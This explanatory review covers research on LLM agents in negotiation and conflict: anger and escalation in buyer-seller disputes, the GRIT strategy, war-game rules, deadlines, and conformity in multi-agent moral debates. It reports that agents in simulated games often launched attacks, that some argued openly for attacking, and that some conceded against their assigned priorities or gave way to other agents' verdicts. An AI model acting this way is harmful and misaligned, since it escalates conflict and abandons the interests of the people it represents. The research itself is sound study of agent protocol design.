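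Rakshit and colleagues had GPT-4o score the emotions in every message of disputes between buyers and sellers. Its anger scores correlated moderately (0.54) with the frustration participants reported. Buyers began angrier than sellers whether or not the dispute settled, but settled and failed disputes diverged almost immediately after the first round. Anger rose on both sides in the failed disputes, while in the settled ones sellers stayed calm and the buyers' anger faded.

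Compassion showed the opposite pattern. Sellers in the settled disputes expressed more of it from the start, and buyers responded with compassion too. In the failed disputes, sellers showed little at the beginning.

This fits Pruitt's account, but it doesn't prove that a calm reply prevents an impasse. Sellers who stayed calm may also have been more willing to give a refund, and a refund would calm most buyers. To separate the effect of calmness from that of willingness to refund, an experimenter would have to decide in advance which sellers stay calm, which is easier with language models than with people.

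### Language models as buyer and seller

*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* compares 248 of the human disputes with simulations in which four models each played both sides of the jersey dispute 250 times. The agents were assigned personalities and priorities that matched the spread among the human participants. A small language model trained to recognise emotions scored the anger in each message from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average over a whole dispute.

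| Players | Average anger | Disputes ending in a walk-away |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.47 | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.47 | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.50 | 53% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.65 | 0% |

By this measure, all four models expressed more anger than people did. Claude expressed by far the most, yet it almost never walked away. Anger also varied less across the models' disputes than across people's.

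Largely the same team reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about Claude in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026). They used the same dispute with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini. They ignored tone and had GPT-4o label what each message did, using the interests, rights and power scheme. Threats, accusations and appeals to rules counted as competitive. An agent escalated if it gave a competitive reply to a non-competitive message, and de-escalated if it gave a non-competitive reply to a competitive one.

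Claude strongly favoured de-escalation and rarely escalated. GPT-4o mini escalated more readily and reacted strongly to competitive messages. People both escalated and de-escalated. In general, the models answered cooperation with cooperation more consistently than people did, and people were more likely to answer one competitive message with another.

People spent the early part of a dispute on the facts and moved on to proposals and concessions later. Most of the models skipped the first stage and opened with proposals, and they conceded earlier and more persistently than people. Claude came closest to the human sequence.

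Human disputes that succeeded differed from those that failed in how the seller replied. Kwon and colleagues' regression results imply that human sellers answered a competitive message in kind about 17 percentage points more often than human buyers. For Claude and GPT-4o mini, the difference was about 26 points. Some of this difference may have little to do with anger. Even a seller who calmly cites a no-refunds policy is counted as competitive, because that appeals to a rule.

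### Angry words and conciliatory offers

Both studies used the same version of Claude, so a change of model can't explain why it seemed so angry in one and so conciliatory in the other. The results differ mainly because the studies measured different things. An agent can complain bitterly in every message while steadily moving towards a deal. Its anger score stays high, but if it keeps answering accusations with offers, it counts as de-escalating under Kwon and colleagues' measure.

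The anger scores also look unreliable for this kind of message. In a Claude dispute published with the first study, the buyer thanks the seller for offering to remove a review and gives up the refund in return for an apology. The classifier scored that message 0.87 for anger, almost as high as the buyer's furious opening at 0.93. A later message, in which the buyer says both of them feel hurt and offers to remove its own review if the seller apologises and does the same, scored 0.83. But the message in which the seller refused to apologise and said "I'm sorry about your nephew" scored only 0.15. The classifier seems to respond to emotional wording even when the message makes a concession. The *KODIS* anger curves came from GPT-4o, so they are not directly comparable with these scores.

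The second study has problems too. GPT-4o's labels were right about 81 per cent of the time on a sample of 25 human disputes. More importantly, Kwon and colleagues instructed every agent to offer a clear trade-off, such as a compromise or concession, whenever it rejected an offer, and to change strategy if the other side clearly refused something. The human participants had no such instructions, which may explain some of the models' early concessions. The instructions can't explain the difference between Claude and GPT-4o mini, because both received the same prompt.

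For a protocol designer, the second measure is probably more useful, because it records how an agent replies to a provocation. But neither measure shows whether a calm agent looked after its side's interests. In the Claude dispute above, the buyer gets an apology but no refund. That may have been a good trade, since the agent said clearing its name mattered most. But the researchers report that some agents' behaviour didn't match the priorities they had been given, so a peaceful ending could be artificial consensus. Kwon and colleagues found that agents with more agreeable personalities scored lower in all three models, while agreeableness had no significant effect on people's scores.

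Neither study tracks anger turn by turn in settled and failed disputes separately, as Rakshit and colleagues did for people, so it is still unclear whether an angry reply makes a model more likely to walk away. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) comes closer to an answer by assigning the emotion in advance. Agents running on five models bargained over a price, and some were told to be angry or happy. Angry buyers got the steepest concessions from sellers, as angry people often do when they bargain, but they rarely reached a deal. Happy buyers reached one most often. An agent told to be angry may be more inclined to quit, so this result doesn't show that the other side retaliated.

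### Rules for answering a threat

If the second angry message starts the spiral, a rule about replies might stop it. Brett, Shapiro and Lytle (1998), in *Breaking the Bonds of Reciprocity in Negotiation*, tested three ways people can stop the spiral. The simplest is to answer a threat with a question or a proposal instead of another threat. Another is to answer with a threat but add a cooperative offer. The third is to point out that the exchange of threats is getting nowhere.

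Suppose the agency's agent threatens to report the hospital to its regulator. The hospital's agent could give a mixed reply, saying that it would contest any complaint but could send daily counts from Monday if the agency drops its request for postcodes. It could also name the pattern by pointing out that the two agents have exchanged three threats without discussing postcodes.

All three techniques succeeded in stopping spirals. Brett and colleagues also found that negotiators who more often traded threats and appeals to rights tended to reach more one-sided results. A spiral can therefore do damage even if the parties eventually reach an agreement. In a later article of practical advice, *Strategic Use of Interests, Rights, and Power to Resolve Disputes*, Lytle, Brett and Shapiro (1999) also discuss how to use rights and power effectively. A protocol that banned every threat would go further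 than they do, and might prevent an agent from mentioning a legal duty.

Mixed replies are fairly easy to turn into a rule: the software could reject any message that contains a threat but no proposal, and ask the agent to rewrite it. It could also name the pattern automatically by notifying both agents after, say, three competitive messages in a row. Both rules depend on recognising a threat, and if the software made as many mistakes as GPT-4o did in labelling the jersey disputes, it would sometimes interrupt agents who were behaving well.

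No one appears to have tested either rule on pairs of LLM agents. Kwon and colleagues' instruction to pair every rejection with a trade-off is similar to a mixed reply, but they gave it to every agent, so they had no comparison group. Running the jersey dispute with and without that one sentence would be an easy way to start.

### Announced concessions

A different remedy has one side make the first move. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the Cold War powers to reduce tension without first reaching a treaty. He called it GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side announces a small concession and carries it out whatever the other side does. It invites a concession in return but doesn't demand one. If the other side reciprocates, the next concession can be larger. Each concession must be small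 enough that the side making it can still defend itself if the other takes advantage.

The hospital's agent could announce that it will send daily counts for one week, send them, and say it would welcome a narrower request from the agency. If the agency asks for even more, the hospital has lost very little and can go back to weekly counts.

Svenn Lindskold and other psychologists tested GRIT in the laboratory in the 1970s and 1980s, mainly with repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. People generally cooperated more with a programmed partner that followed GRIT than with one that followed other strategies, such as copying the person's last move. A concession is easy to recognise in these games because the players have only two moves and can see the payoffs. In a text negotiation, the other side may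 miss a concession or suspect a trick, so a protocol would probably need a separate message type for announcing concessions and a way to check that they were made.

The rules of the negotiation must also let a party make a small first concession without losing much. In Payne's nuclear game, a side that conceded alone lost ground, so GRIT would have been a poor strategy regardless of how the models tended to behave.

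LLM agents have used GRIT in at least one experiment, though it wasn't a test of GRIT alone. In *ALSO*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) wrote 12 strategy instructions for agents in simulated social situations. One of these, GRIT, told the agent to announce and carry out a small concession when talks were deadlocked. A learning algorithm chose an instruction for each agent at every turn. In one scenario, a homeowner wants a cousin's partner to move out, and the partner wants to stay. Without the instructions, the two agents repeated themselves until time ran out. When given instructions, the agents first acknowledged each other's concerns, and GRIT followed at turn eight. They agreed that the partner would look for another home and stay a couple more weeks.

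This is only one conversation, and GRIT wasn't the only instruction involved. Across 450 scenarios, all 12 strategies scored slightly better than no strategy. The average score was 3.79 without a strategy and 4.00 for the two best strategies, neither of which was GRIT. The algorithm chose strategies to suit the situation, so these averages don't show what GRIT would achieve if a protocol required it every time.

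Requiring unilateral concessions could also cause harm. Kwon and colleagues' agents already conceded earlier than people, and the rule could push an agent like Claude to concede more than its side can safely give up. GPT-4o mini, which escalated more readily, might benefit from the same rule. A test of GRIT on LLM agents would therefore need to include several models and measure what each side gave up as well as whether the threats stopped.

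## Message channels, number of parties and time limits

Besides setting rules for what agents write, such as how they answer a threat, a protocol designer can change how many agents take part, whether they can read each other's messages, and when the negotiation ends. Chupilkin tests each of these changes separately in a game of attack and restraint. All of them had large effects, but the timing of the attacks casts doubt on Chupilkin's explanation for one.

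### Adding a third agent

The table shows the share of games that ended in attack under Chupilkin's four sets of rules. Each figure for a single model is based on 20 games, so one game changes it by five percentage points.

| Model | Baseline | Third agent | Known last period | Public message log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
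| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

GPT-5 attacked so readily that adding a third agent led to only one more war, and the message log prevented only one. Sonnet kept the peace in every baseline game but not when a third agent joined.

Some of the increase in wars with a third agent comes from having more agents that could start one. Two GPT-5 Mini agents avoided war in a quarter of the baseline games, as they would if each independently held back half the time. At that rate, three agents would all hold back in only one game in eight, so wars would rise from 75 to 87.5 per cent of games even if no agent behaved differently. The actual figure with three agents was 95 per cent.

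Agents were also more likely to attack in the three-agent games. Across the four models, 149 of 240 agents attacked (62 per cent), compared with 79 of 160 in the two-agent games (49 per cent). In their written explanations, agents in the three-agent games referred more often to the danger that somebody would strike first, and each of them had to trust two partners instead of one.

If a second hospital joined the talks with the agency, the risk of a breakdown could rise because there would be one more agent that might walk out, and each agent would have more reason to expect another to do so. The agency could avoid this by negotiating with each hospital separately, provided that neither agreement depends on the other.

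### Why a known last round leads to attack

Telling the agents that the game would last exactly ten periods led to war in all 80 games. Sonnet accounted for 20 of the 28 additional wars, because the other models were already attacking in most baseline games.

Game theorists explain this kind of collapse with backward induction, which means reasoning from the last move to the first. Chupilkin gave the models only a ranking of outcomes, but numbers make the argument easier to follow. Suppose an agent scores 4 for attacking an opponent that holds back, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both attack, and 1 for holding back while the other attacks.

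In period 10, attacking is better whatever the other agent does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other attacks. Both agents can work this out in advance, so each expects the other to attack in period 10. Restraint in period 9 can't secure peace in period 10, so an agent that cares only about how the game ends should attack in period 9 too. The same argument then applies to period 8, and so on back to period 1.

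However, the ranking alone doesn't guarantee this result. Suppose agents collect a score in every period until somebody attacks. An agent that attacks a passive opponent in period 9 earns 4 and ends the game. If both instead hold back in period 9 and attack in period 10, each earns 3 and then 2, for a total of 5. Two agents that trusted each other would then have good reason to keep the peace for nine periods. If a mutual attack scored 0 and being attacked while passive scored −1, the ranking would be the same, but waiting would earn only 3 in total, less than the 4 from attacking in period 9, so agents would again have reason to attack early.

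Chupilkin avoided numbers so that the results would not depend on an arbitrary scale. But the baseline prompt, the only one Chupilkin published, doesn't specify whether peaceful periods add up. Gemini had to make its own assumption about this when it concluded that attacking from the start was the only consistent strategy.

Three-quarters of these wars began in period 1 and only one began in period 10, so the agents were not simply waiting for a last chance to attack. In 28 of the 80 games, only one agent attacked, which means the two had not reached the same conclusion from the argument.

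When the agents knew when the interaction would end, 27.3 per cent of their explanations mentioned backward induction, compared with 1.2 per cent in the baseline. Chupilkin treats these explanations as a record of what the agents considered before choosing. But the published prompt lists the action first and the reasoning last, so a model that answers in that order writes its explanation after its choice, although some models also reason privately before they answer.

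People usually cooperate for longer. In experiments that Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker published in 1986, people repeatedly played a ten-period Prisoner's Dilemma. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end, but defected slightly earlier as they gained more experience. Waiting is more dangerous in Chupilkin's game because the victim of a first attack has no next move, whereas Selten and Stoecker's game continued after a defection, so players could retaliate.

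### Did messages keep the peace?

With a public message log, the share of games that ended in war fell from 65 to 42.5 per cent. Chupilkin attributes this to the agents using the log to build trust and agree on informal rules. Some of the messages look like diplomacy. GPT-5 proposed that an agent should announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND" before breaking the peace, so that neither side would need to fear a surprise. GPT-5 Mini repeatedly promised restraint for the current period and asked the other agent to do the same. Sonnet praised the partnership and counted the peaceful periods so far.

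But an agent could read these messages only from the next period, and almost every war began in period 1 (51 of 52 in the baseline and 33 of 34 with the message log). The whole reduction of 18 wars therefore came in period 1, before any agent had read a message.

After period 1, there was almost no conflict left for messages to prevent. Of the 29 baseline games that survived the first period without a shared log, 28 stayed peaceful to the end, as did 46 of 47 with the log. Most of the friendly messages therefore come from games in which the agents would probably have kept the peace anyway.

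Chupilkin also notes that the remaining wars were more often one-sided. Mutual wars fell from 27 to 7 with the log, while one-sided wars barely changed, from 25 to 27. Chupilkin infers that messages are especially good at preventing mutual first strikes, but a simpler explanation is possible. Agents attacked less often overall with the log, 41 times out of 160 instead of 79, and when each agent is less likely to attack, two attacks in the same period become rarer still.

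Writing a message can't explain the difference either, because agents filled in a message field under every set of rules. The baseline program didn't deliver the messages. The published baseline prompt includes a request for a message but no explanation of whether anyone will read it.

The remaining explanation is the prompt's description of the log. Agents may have held back in period 1 because they expected to be able to talk later, which makes a peaceful future more valuable. Or the models may have responded to the wording itself, because the mention of messages made the game look like an exercise in cooperation. Outside researchers can't tell how likely this is without the text of the communication prompt.

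Announcing a channel would help if the prospect of talking is enough, but if the prompt's wording produced the benefit, a more neutral description of the channel might remove it. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by announcing a log but never delivering the messages, and by varying the description. To test the effect of the messages themselves, the experimenter would have to let the agents exchange some before their first choice.

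Even then, the effect would depend heavily on the model. Almost all the reduction came from Gemini, with eight fewer wars, and GPT-5 Mini, with nine fewer. Nearly half of GPT-5's public messages were open arguments for attacking, so a channel used for promises can also be used for threats.

### How talk affects people

Research on people gives no simple answer on whether talking helps. The best-known discouraging result comes from *Studies of interpersonal bargaining* (Deutsch and Krauss, 1962). In its trucking game, two players each ran a company that had to get a truck to its destination as quickly as possible. The shortest route for both included the same one-lane road, and if the trucks met head-on, one or both had to reverse. Each player could also take a private route, but it was 50% longer and lost money.

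PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023) describes how the researchers added gates to the road. A player with a gate could close it and block the other truck. In one version both players had gates, in another only one did, and in a third neither did. Each player made 20 trips and was told to earn as much as possible for themselves and ignore the other player's profit.

Pairs with no gates did best, pairs with one gate did worse, and pairs with two gates did worst. According to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, the pairs with no gates soon learned to share the road, and each player made a profit on average. Even a player without a gate did better when only the other player had one than when both did, so being able to answer a threat left both players worse off.

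The players then got headsets and could talk whenever they wanted, but this made no significant difference to their profits. Many hardly spoke, and some later said they found it awkward to start a conversation with a stranger. In a third experiment, everyone had to say something on every trip. This helped pairs with one gate do nearly as well as pairs with none, but it did little for pairs with two gates.

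*The Face of Bargaining*, an early report of these findings, connects the failures to the players' need to save face. Giving way looks weak after a threat but can look generous after a polite request. The content of the conversation also matters. In a follow-up published in 1966, Krauss and Deutsch coached some players to propose solutions fair to both sides, and they did better than uncoached players.

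Talk looks much more useful in experiments on social dilemmas, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis found that discussion raised cooperation by roughly 40 percentage points. Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis also found a large effect, which was much stronger for face-to-face talk (1.21 standard deviations) than for written messages (0.46). Talk helped more in larger groups.

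Differences in set-up probably explain much of this contrast. In a typical social dilemma experiment, people discuss the problem before they choose, and no one can block anyone else while they talk. The truckers talked while time was costing them money and a closed gate was provoking them. They also had to coordinate on every trip, since only one truck could go first.

LLM agents usually exchange text, so the weaker effect of written messages is the better guide to what their promises might achieve. An agent that has to send a message on its turn does avoid one of the truckers' problems, staying silent out of shyness. But all of Chupilkin's agents could attack, which resembles the two-gate version, where compulsory talk barely helped.

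For the hospital and the agency, the gates are the hospital's power to cut off its data and the agency's power to call in the regulator. A protocol can't abolish these powers, and an agent may sometimes need to mention them. But the protocol could let only human managers use them, so that neither agent could do so in the middle of an argument. It is unknown whether this would make LLM agents less likely to escalate, and the evidence on how threats affect people is mixed. In some later bargaining experiments, people used threats as signals and coordinated better as a result.

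### Negotiating against a clock

Chupilkin's agents counted periods, but many real deadlines are times of day. The hospital, for example, might need to agree on a reporting scheme before its laboratory closes at six. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) tested whether language models can handle such a deadline.

Two agents, a manager and a job candidate, negotiated over seven issues, including salary, holidays and location. Each had a private table of points. Some issues were pure conflicts, while others allowed trades that benefited both. On each turn, an agent wrote a message and could propose a full package, accept the other's latest offer or leave for an outside option worth 4,500 points.

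The two agents had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to negotiate, and no clock of their own. For each message, the program deducted the time it would take to speak it at 150 words a minute, and it told both agents about this rule. In the control version, the agents learned the time limit once, at the start. In the other version, each message also came with the time left, such as "137 seconds left".

GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the version of GPT-5.1 then used in ChatGPT, reached a deal in 12 of 300 control negotiations and in 97 of 300 when it could see the time left. With the longest time limit, its success rate rose from 11 to 56 per cent.

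The countdown hardly changed the offers. With or without it, opening offers were worth about 20,000 points to the two sides combined, far more than the 9,000 points from their outside options. But the odds of an agent accepting an offer were about six times as high with the countdown, after allowing for the time limit and the offer's value to the recipient.

Sehgal and colleagues then replaced the clock with a limit of five to nine turns, and the same model reached a deal in 98 to 100 per cent of negotiations. More chances to speak can't explain the improvement, because the control pairs exchanged 6.7 messages on average before time ran out, yet pairs with only five turns almost always agreed. The model could bargain well enough, but it kept making counter-offers when it should have accepted.

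A vague warning led to even more deals than the countdown. Every message carried a note that the deadline was approaching and the agent should act with urgency, without saying how much time was left. Difficulty calculating the remaining time was therefore not the only obstacle to reaching deals. But the note appeared from the start, even when plenty of time remained. Such pressure could also push an agent into a bad deal, which a high success rate would not reveal.

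The next table compares the models. The first two columns of figures describe the control version.

| Model | Words per message | Messages per negotiation | Deals when told the limit once | Deals when shown the time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 106 | 5.8 | 44.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 48 | 7.7 | 31.3% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 3.8 | 12.3% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 93 | 6.7 | 4.0% | 32.3% |
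| GPT-5 | 141 | 2.5 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 216 | 2.7 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | 208 | 2.9 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, medium reasoning | 153 | 3.3 | 0% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, highest reasoning | 142 | 3.2 | 0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | 49 | 1.9 | 0% | 3.0% |

The countdown had a statistically significant benefit in only half of these ten comparisons. Many models had little chance to benefit, because their long messages or long private reasoning used up the time. GPT-5 produced about 1,800 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per message and rarely got beyond a third message. Sehgal and colleagues suspect that Claude negotiated poorly for strategic reasons. Its long messages are a simpler explanation, since 208 words took 83 seconds and the pair shared four to six minutes.

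In follow-up tests, asking the agents to estimate the time themselves raised the share of deals from 1.7 to 35.7 per cent for GPT-5.1-chat-latest and from 43.3 to 55.7 per cent for GPT-4.1, but lowered it slightly for GPT-5-mini. When speaking time was not counted, GPT-5-mini reached deals in at least 95 per cent of control negotiations, but in only 21 to 60 per cent of those where it was told to track time. For all three models, repeating the original limit on every turn was less useful than showing the time left.

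These models date from 2025, and newer ones may keep better track of time. Even so, a protocol can easily include the remaining time in each message. A cap on message length would also stop one agent from using up both sides' time with long messages. Unless an outside event sets the deadline, a limit on turns seems safer than a time limit.

### Deadlines for people

People often wait until the last moment to agree. In 1988, Alvin Roth, Keith Murnighan and Françoise Schoumaker reported experiments in which people bargaining under a fixed time limit reached a large share of their agreements just before the end. This clustering was more consistent across experiments than the terms of the agreements. Lawsuits follow a similar pattern. In one sample published in 1983, 70 per cent of cases settled in the last 30 days before trial, and 13 per cent on the day of the trial.

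Waiting lets each side see whether the other will concede first, but it's risky when time is short. At a Turkish university, pairs of students bargained by chat over a salary budget and earned nothing from the bargaining if they failed to agree. The failure rate was 4.5 per cent with ten minutes, 31.4 per cent with 90 seconds and 38.1 per cent with 45 seconds. Even the most hurried pairs had time for several offers and counter-offers. Time pressure did most harm when a pair's first proposals were far apart.

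People can also run out of time while good offers are available, so the language models' failures are not necessarily peculiar to machines. Sehgal and colleagues did not test people on their hiring task. A direct comparison would need people to negotiate with and without a visible clock, under the same charge for speaking.

A 1998 meta-analysis by Alice Stuhlmacher and colleagues found that people generally concede and cooperate more when they negotiate under time pressure. But a 1986 study by Peter Carnevale and Edward Lawler found that time pressure led to poor agreements or none when negotiators cared only about their own results, which is the goal most experimenters give LLM agents.

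### When to announce the end

Announcing the last round led to war in all of Chupilkin's games, while Sehgal and colleagues' agents almost always agreed when they knew how many turns they had. The results probably differ because of what the last move can achieve. Chupilkin's agents could use it to gain an advantage without fear of retaliation. In Payne's nuclear game, too, the side that was ahead at the deadline won. In the hiring task, by contrast, an agent that refused a good final offer also hurt itself.

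Announcing a last round would therefore be fairly safe for the hospital and the agency if failing to agree would leave both without a data link. It would be riskier if the agency could use the final turn to file a complaint that the hospital had no chance to answer. In that case, a designer could leave the number of rounds open or guarantee the hospital a reply.

A limit on turns also affects who gets the better deal. Suppose the two organisations must divide a grant of $100,000 for the data link, and the funder withdraws $20,000 after each refusal. The hospital makes the first offer and the agency makes the second and last. In the last round, the agency could keep nearly all of the remaining $80,000, because the hospital would get nothing if it refused. The hospital must therefore offer the agency about $80,000 at the start and keep about $20,000.

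Adding one more round reverses the result. The hospital would make the last offer, when $60,000 remained, so the agency would have to offer it about $60,000 in the second round and keep $20,000. The hospital could therefore offer the agency $20,000 at the start and keep $80,000. These figures assume that both sides reason perfectly and care only about money. People often reject such lopsided offers, but the example shows why neither party should choose the number of rounds alone.

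### Costs of delay and pauses

A cost of delay, such as the shrinking grant, gives the parties a reason to agree early even when no deadline is near. *Deadline Effects in Sequential Bargaining* reports an experiment in which people divided a sum of money over several rounds. They agreed earlier when the sum shrank, and also when they took turns making offers. A cost of delay can therefore reduce the last-minute rush, but it doesn't guarantee a friendly negotiation. Many of the truckers blocked the road even though they lost money with every second of delay.

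An LLM agent has a reason to avoid delay only if its goal or instructions give it one. Its owner pays for every extra message, but the agent has no reason to save that money if it doesn't count towards the agent's score. A designer could deduct points for each turn. This would also put more pressure on the party that needs the agreement most, so the hospital might want a smaller penalty than the agency.

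A pause, unlike a deadline, makes the parties wait before they can answer. Some of the clearest evidence that waiting can help people comes from the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In experiments by Veronika Grimm and Friederike Mengel (2011), people accepted fewer than 20 per cent of low offers when they had to answer at once, but 60 to 80 per cent after a delay of about ten minutes.

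Waiting longer doesn't always reduce rejections. Jörg Oechssler, Andreas Roider and Patrick Schmitz (2015) gave people 24 hours to reconsider. Rejections became rarer when players were dividing lottery tickets for large prizes, but not when they were dividing cash. More acceptances aren't always better either, because a person who calms down and accepts a very unequal split earns some money but may give up a fair objection.

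In a full negotiation, the effect of a break also depends on what the parties think about during it, and someone who spends it going over grievances may come back angrier. Fieke Harinck and Carsten De Dreu (2008) found that people who spent a break in a cooperative frame of mind reached better joint outcomes than those in a competitive one.

A language model doesn't run between messages unless a program calls it, so an empty pause wouldn't change an LLM agent. A pause could still help if it gave the agent something new to work with. The hospital's agent could use one to ask a privacy officer whether daily counts are acceptable, or to write a private note on what the agency needs. Elbaum and Panter's agents, which were playing a wargame, escalated less when they had to write about de-escalation before each move. No one appears to have tested breaks in ordinary negotiations between LLM agents.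 A useful experiment would interrupt some pairs after their third exchange of threats and compare an empty pause, a private note and new instructions from the agents' owners.

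## Speaking order and agreement by conformity

The agreement two agents reach can depend on which of them spoke first, even when neither makes threats and both have plenty of time. If the hospital's agent reads the agency's view before giving its own, it may adopt that view. If both have to answer at the same time, each starts with a position to defend. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) compared these two arrangements on moral questions in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*.

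### The same dilemmas in parallel and in sequence

The questions came from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and readers decide who was to blame. Sachdeva and van Nuenen collected 3,272 posts from early 2025 and kept the 1,000 on which readers disagreed most. For each post, a model could blame the poster, the other party, both or neither, or answer that the post left out too much to judge. The three main models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

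In the parallel format, the models gave their verdicts and short explanations at the same time. If they disagreed, each read the other's answer and both replied again. In the sequential format, they answered in a fixed order, so the second model read the first one's verdict before giving its own. Either way, a debate ended when the models agreed or after four rounds. The prompt stated that finding the correct verdict mattered more than consensus. About half of the more than 30,000 debates were between these three models, and the rest also included open-weight models.

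The table shows the parallel debates. The last column gives the share of dilemmas in which each model changed its first verdict.

| Pair | Agreed in round one | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed first verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT-4.1 | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT-4.1 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

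The published shares for Claude and Gemini add up to 103 per cent, so one of them must be wrong, but the contrast in the last column is much too large for this error to matter. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only six of its 1,000 debates with Gemini, so nearly all their later agreements came from Gemini changing its verdict.

In the sequential format, GPT-4.1 gave way instead. Almost 90 per cent of the debates ended in round one when Claude went first, compared with about 40 per cent when GPT-4.1 went first. Gemini also usually agreed at once when it went second, whichever model it followed.

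Claude and GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in 66 per cent of dilemmas when neither could see the other's answer. Agreement rose by roughly 24 percentage points when GPT-4.1 read Claude's verdict first. More surprisingly, it fell to 40 per cent when Claude read GPT-4.1's verdict first, perhaps because Claude then had a finished argument to criticise.

When all three models answered in sequence, nearly every debate reached consensus, and the speaking order could change the verdict. When GPT-4.1 went first and Claude last, more than 70 per cent of the verdicts were that only the other party was to blame, which was GPT-4.1's usual choice. The effect disappeared when Claude went second.

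### Inertia and conformity

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate two influences on each verdict. Inertia is the pull of a model's own last verdict. Conformity is the pull of verdicts that other agents have already given, and it can differ between earlier rounds and the current one. Each possible verdict *v* gets a score:

score(*v*) = θ + φ + α × (1 if the model's last verdict was *v*, otherwise 0) + γ_prev × (number of verdicts for *v* in earlier rounds) + γ_within × (number of verdicts for *v* so far in this round)

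Here θ is the model's general preference for that verdict, φ reflects how well the verdict fits the dilemma, α represents inertia, and the two γs represent conformity. The probability of a verdict is *e* raised to its score, divided by the sum of *e* raised to each of the five verdicts' scores.

| Model | Inertia (α) | Conformity to earlier rounds (γ_prev) | Conformity within the round (γ_within) |
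|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.12 | 0.26 | 2.22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.48 | 0.39 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.02 | −0.01 | 1.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.29 | −0.13 | −0.70 |

Suppose only two verdicts are plausible, GPT-4.1 favours neither, and Claude blames the author. In the sequential format, Claude speaks first and GPT-4.1 has no earlier verdict of its own. Blaming the author scores 2.22 and clearing the author scores 0. Since *e* to the power 2.22 is about 9.2, the probability that GPT-4.1 agrees with Claude is 9.2 / (9.2 + 1), or 90 per cent.

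Suppose that, in the parallel format, GPT-4.1 clears the author in round one and Claude blames the author. In round two, GPT-4.1's own verdict scores 2.12 and Claude's scores 0.26, so GPT-4.1 keeps its verdict with a probability of 87 per cent.

If the same disagreement reached round two of a sequential debate, Claude would repeat its verdict just before GPT-4.1 replied, and blaming the author would score 0.26 + 2.22 = 2.48 against 2.12. GPT-4.1 would switch 59 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent in the parallel format, even though Claude had given the same verdict in both.

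These probabilities are illustrative, because GPT-4.1 did have a leaning and blamed only the other party in about 80 per cent of its first verdicts. The estimates also depend on what else the statistical model includes. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen allowed for differences between individual debates, GPT-4.1's inertia fell to 1.81 and its conformity within the round fell to 1.83, though the ranking of the three models stayed the same.

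DeepSeek-V3.2 was as hard to move as GPT-4.1 in the parallel format, but it didn't become compliant in the sequential one. Its negative estimate means that when the other agent gave a verdict in the same round, the odds of DeepSeek choosing that verdict roughly halved. A designer couldn't predict from the two models' stubbornness in parallel debates how either would behave when speaking second.

Some changes of verdict may have little to do with the other agent. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave each model the same dilemmas alone, with a simpler prompt, GPT-4.1 repeated its first debate verdict about 86 per cent of the time, Claude about 75 per cent and Gemini only 54 per cent. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to reconsider multiple-choice questions on which five copies of it had disagreed, and 37 per cent of answers changed even though the model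 could not see the other copies' answers. Of the answers that did not change, 29 per cent switched to another copy's answer once the model could see what the other copies had answered. Conformity therefore does occur, but counting every revision as conformity overstates it.

Changing the instructions affected the parallel debates less than changing the format did. When the prompt gave consensus and correctness equal weight, all three models revised more often, but GPT-4.1 still revised least. Sachdeva and van Nuenen write that consensus did not rise, but their figures show failures to reach consensus falling from 17.4 to 7.3 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Gemini and from 9.4 to 6.2 per cent for Claude and GPT-4.1, while rising slightly for Claude and Gemini.

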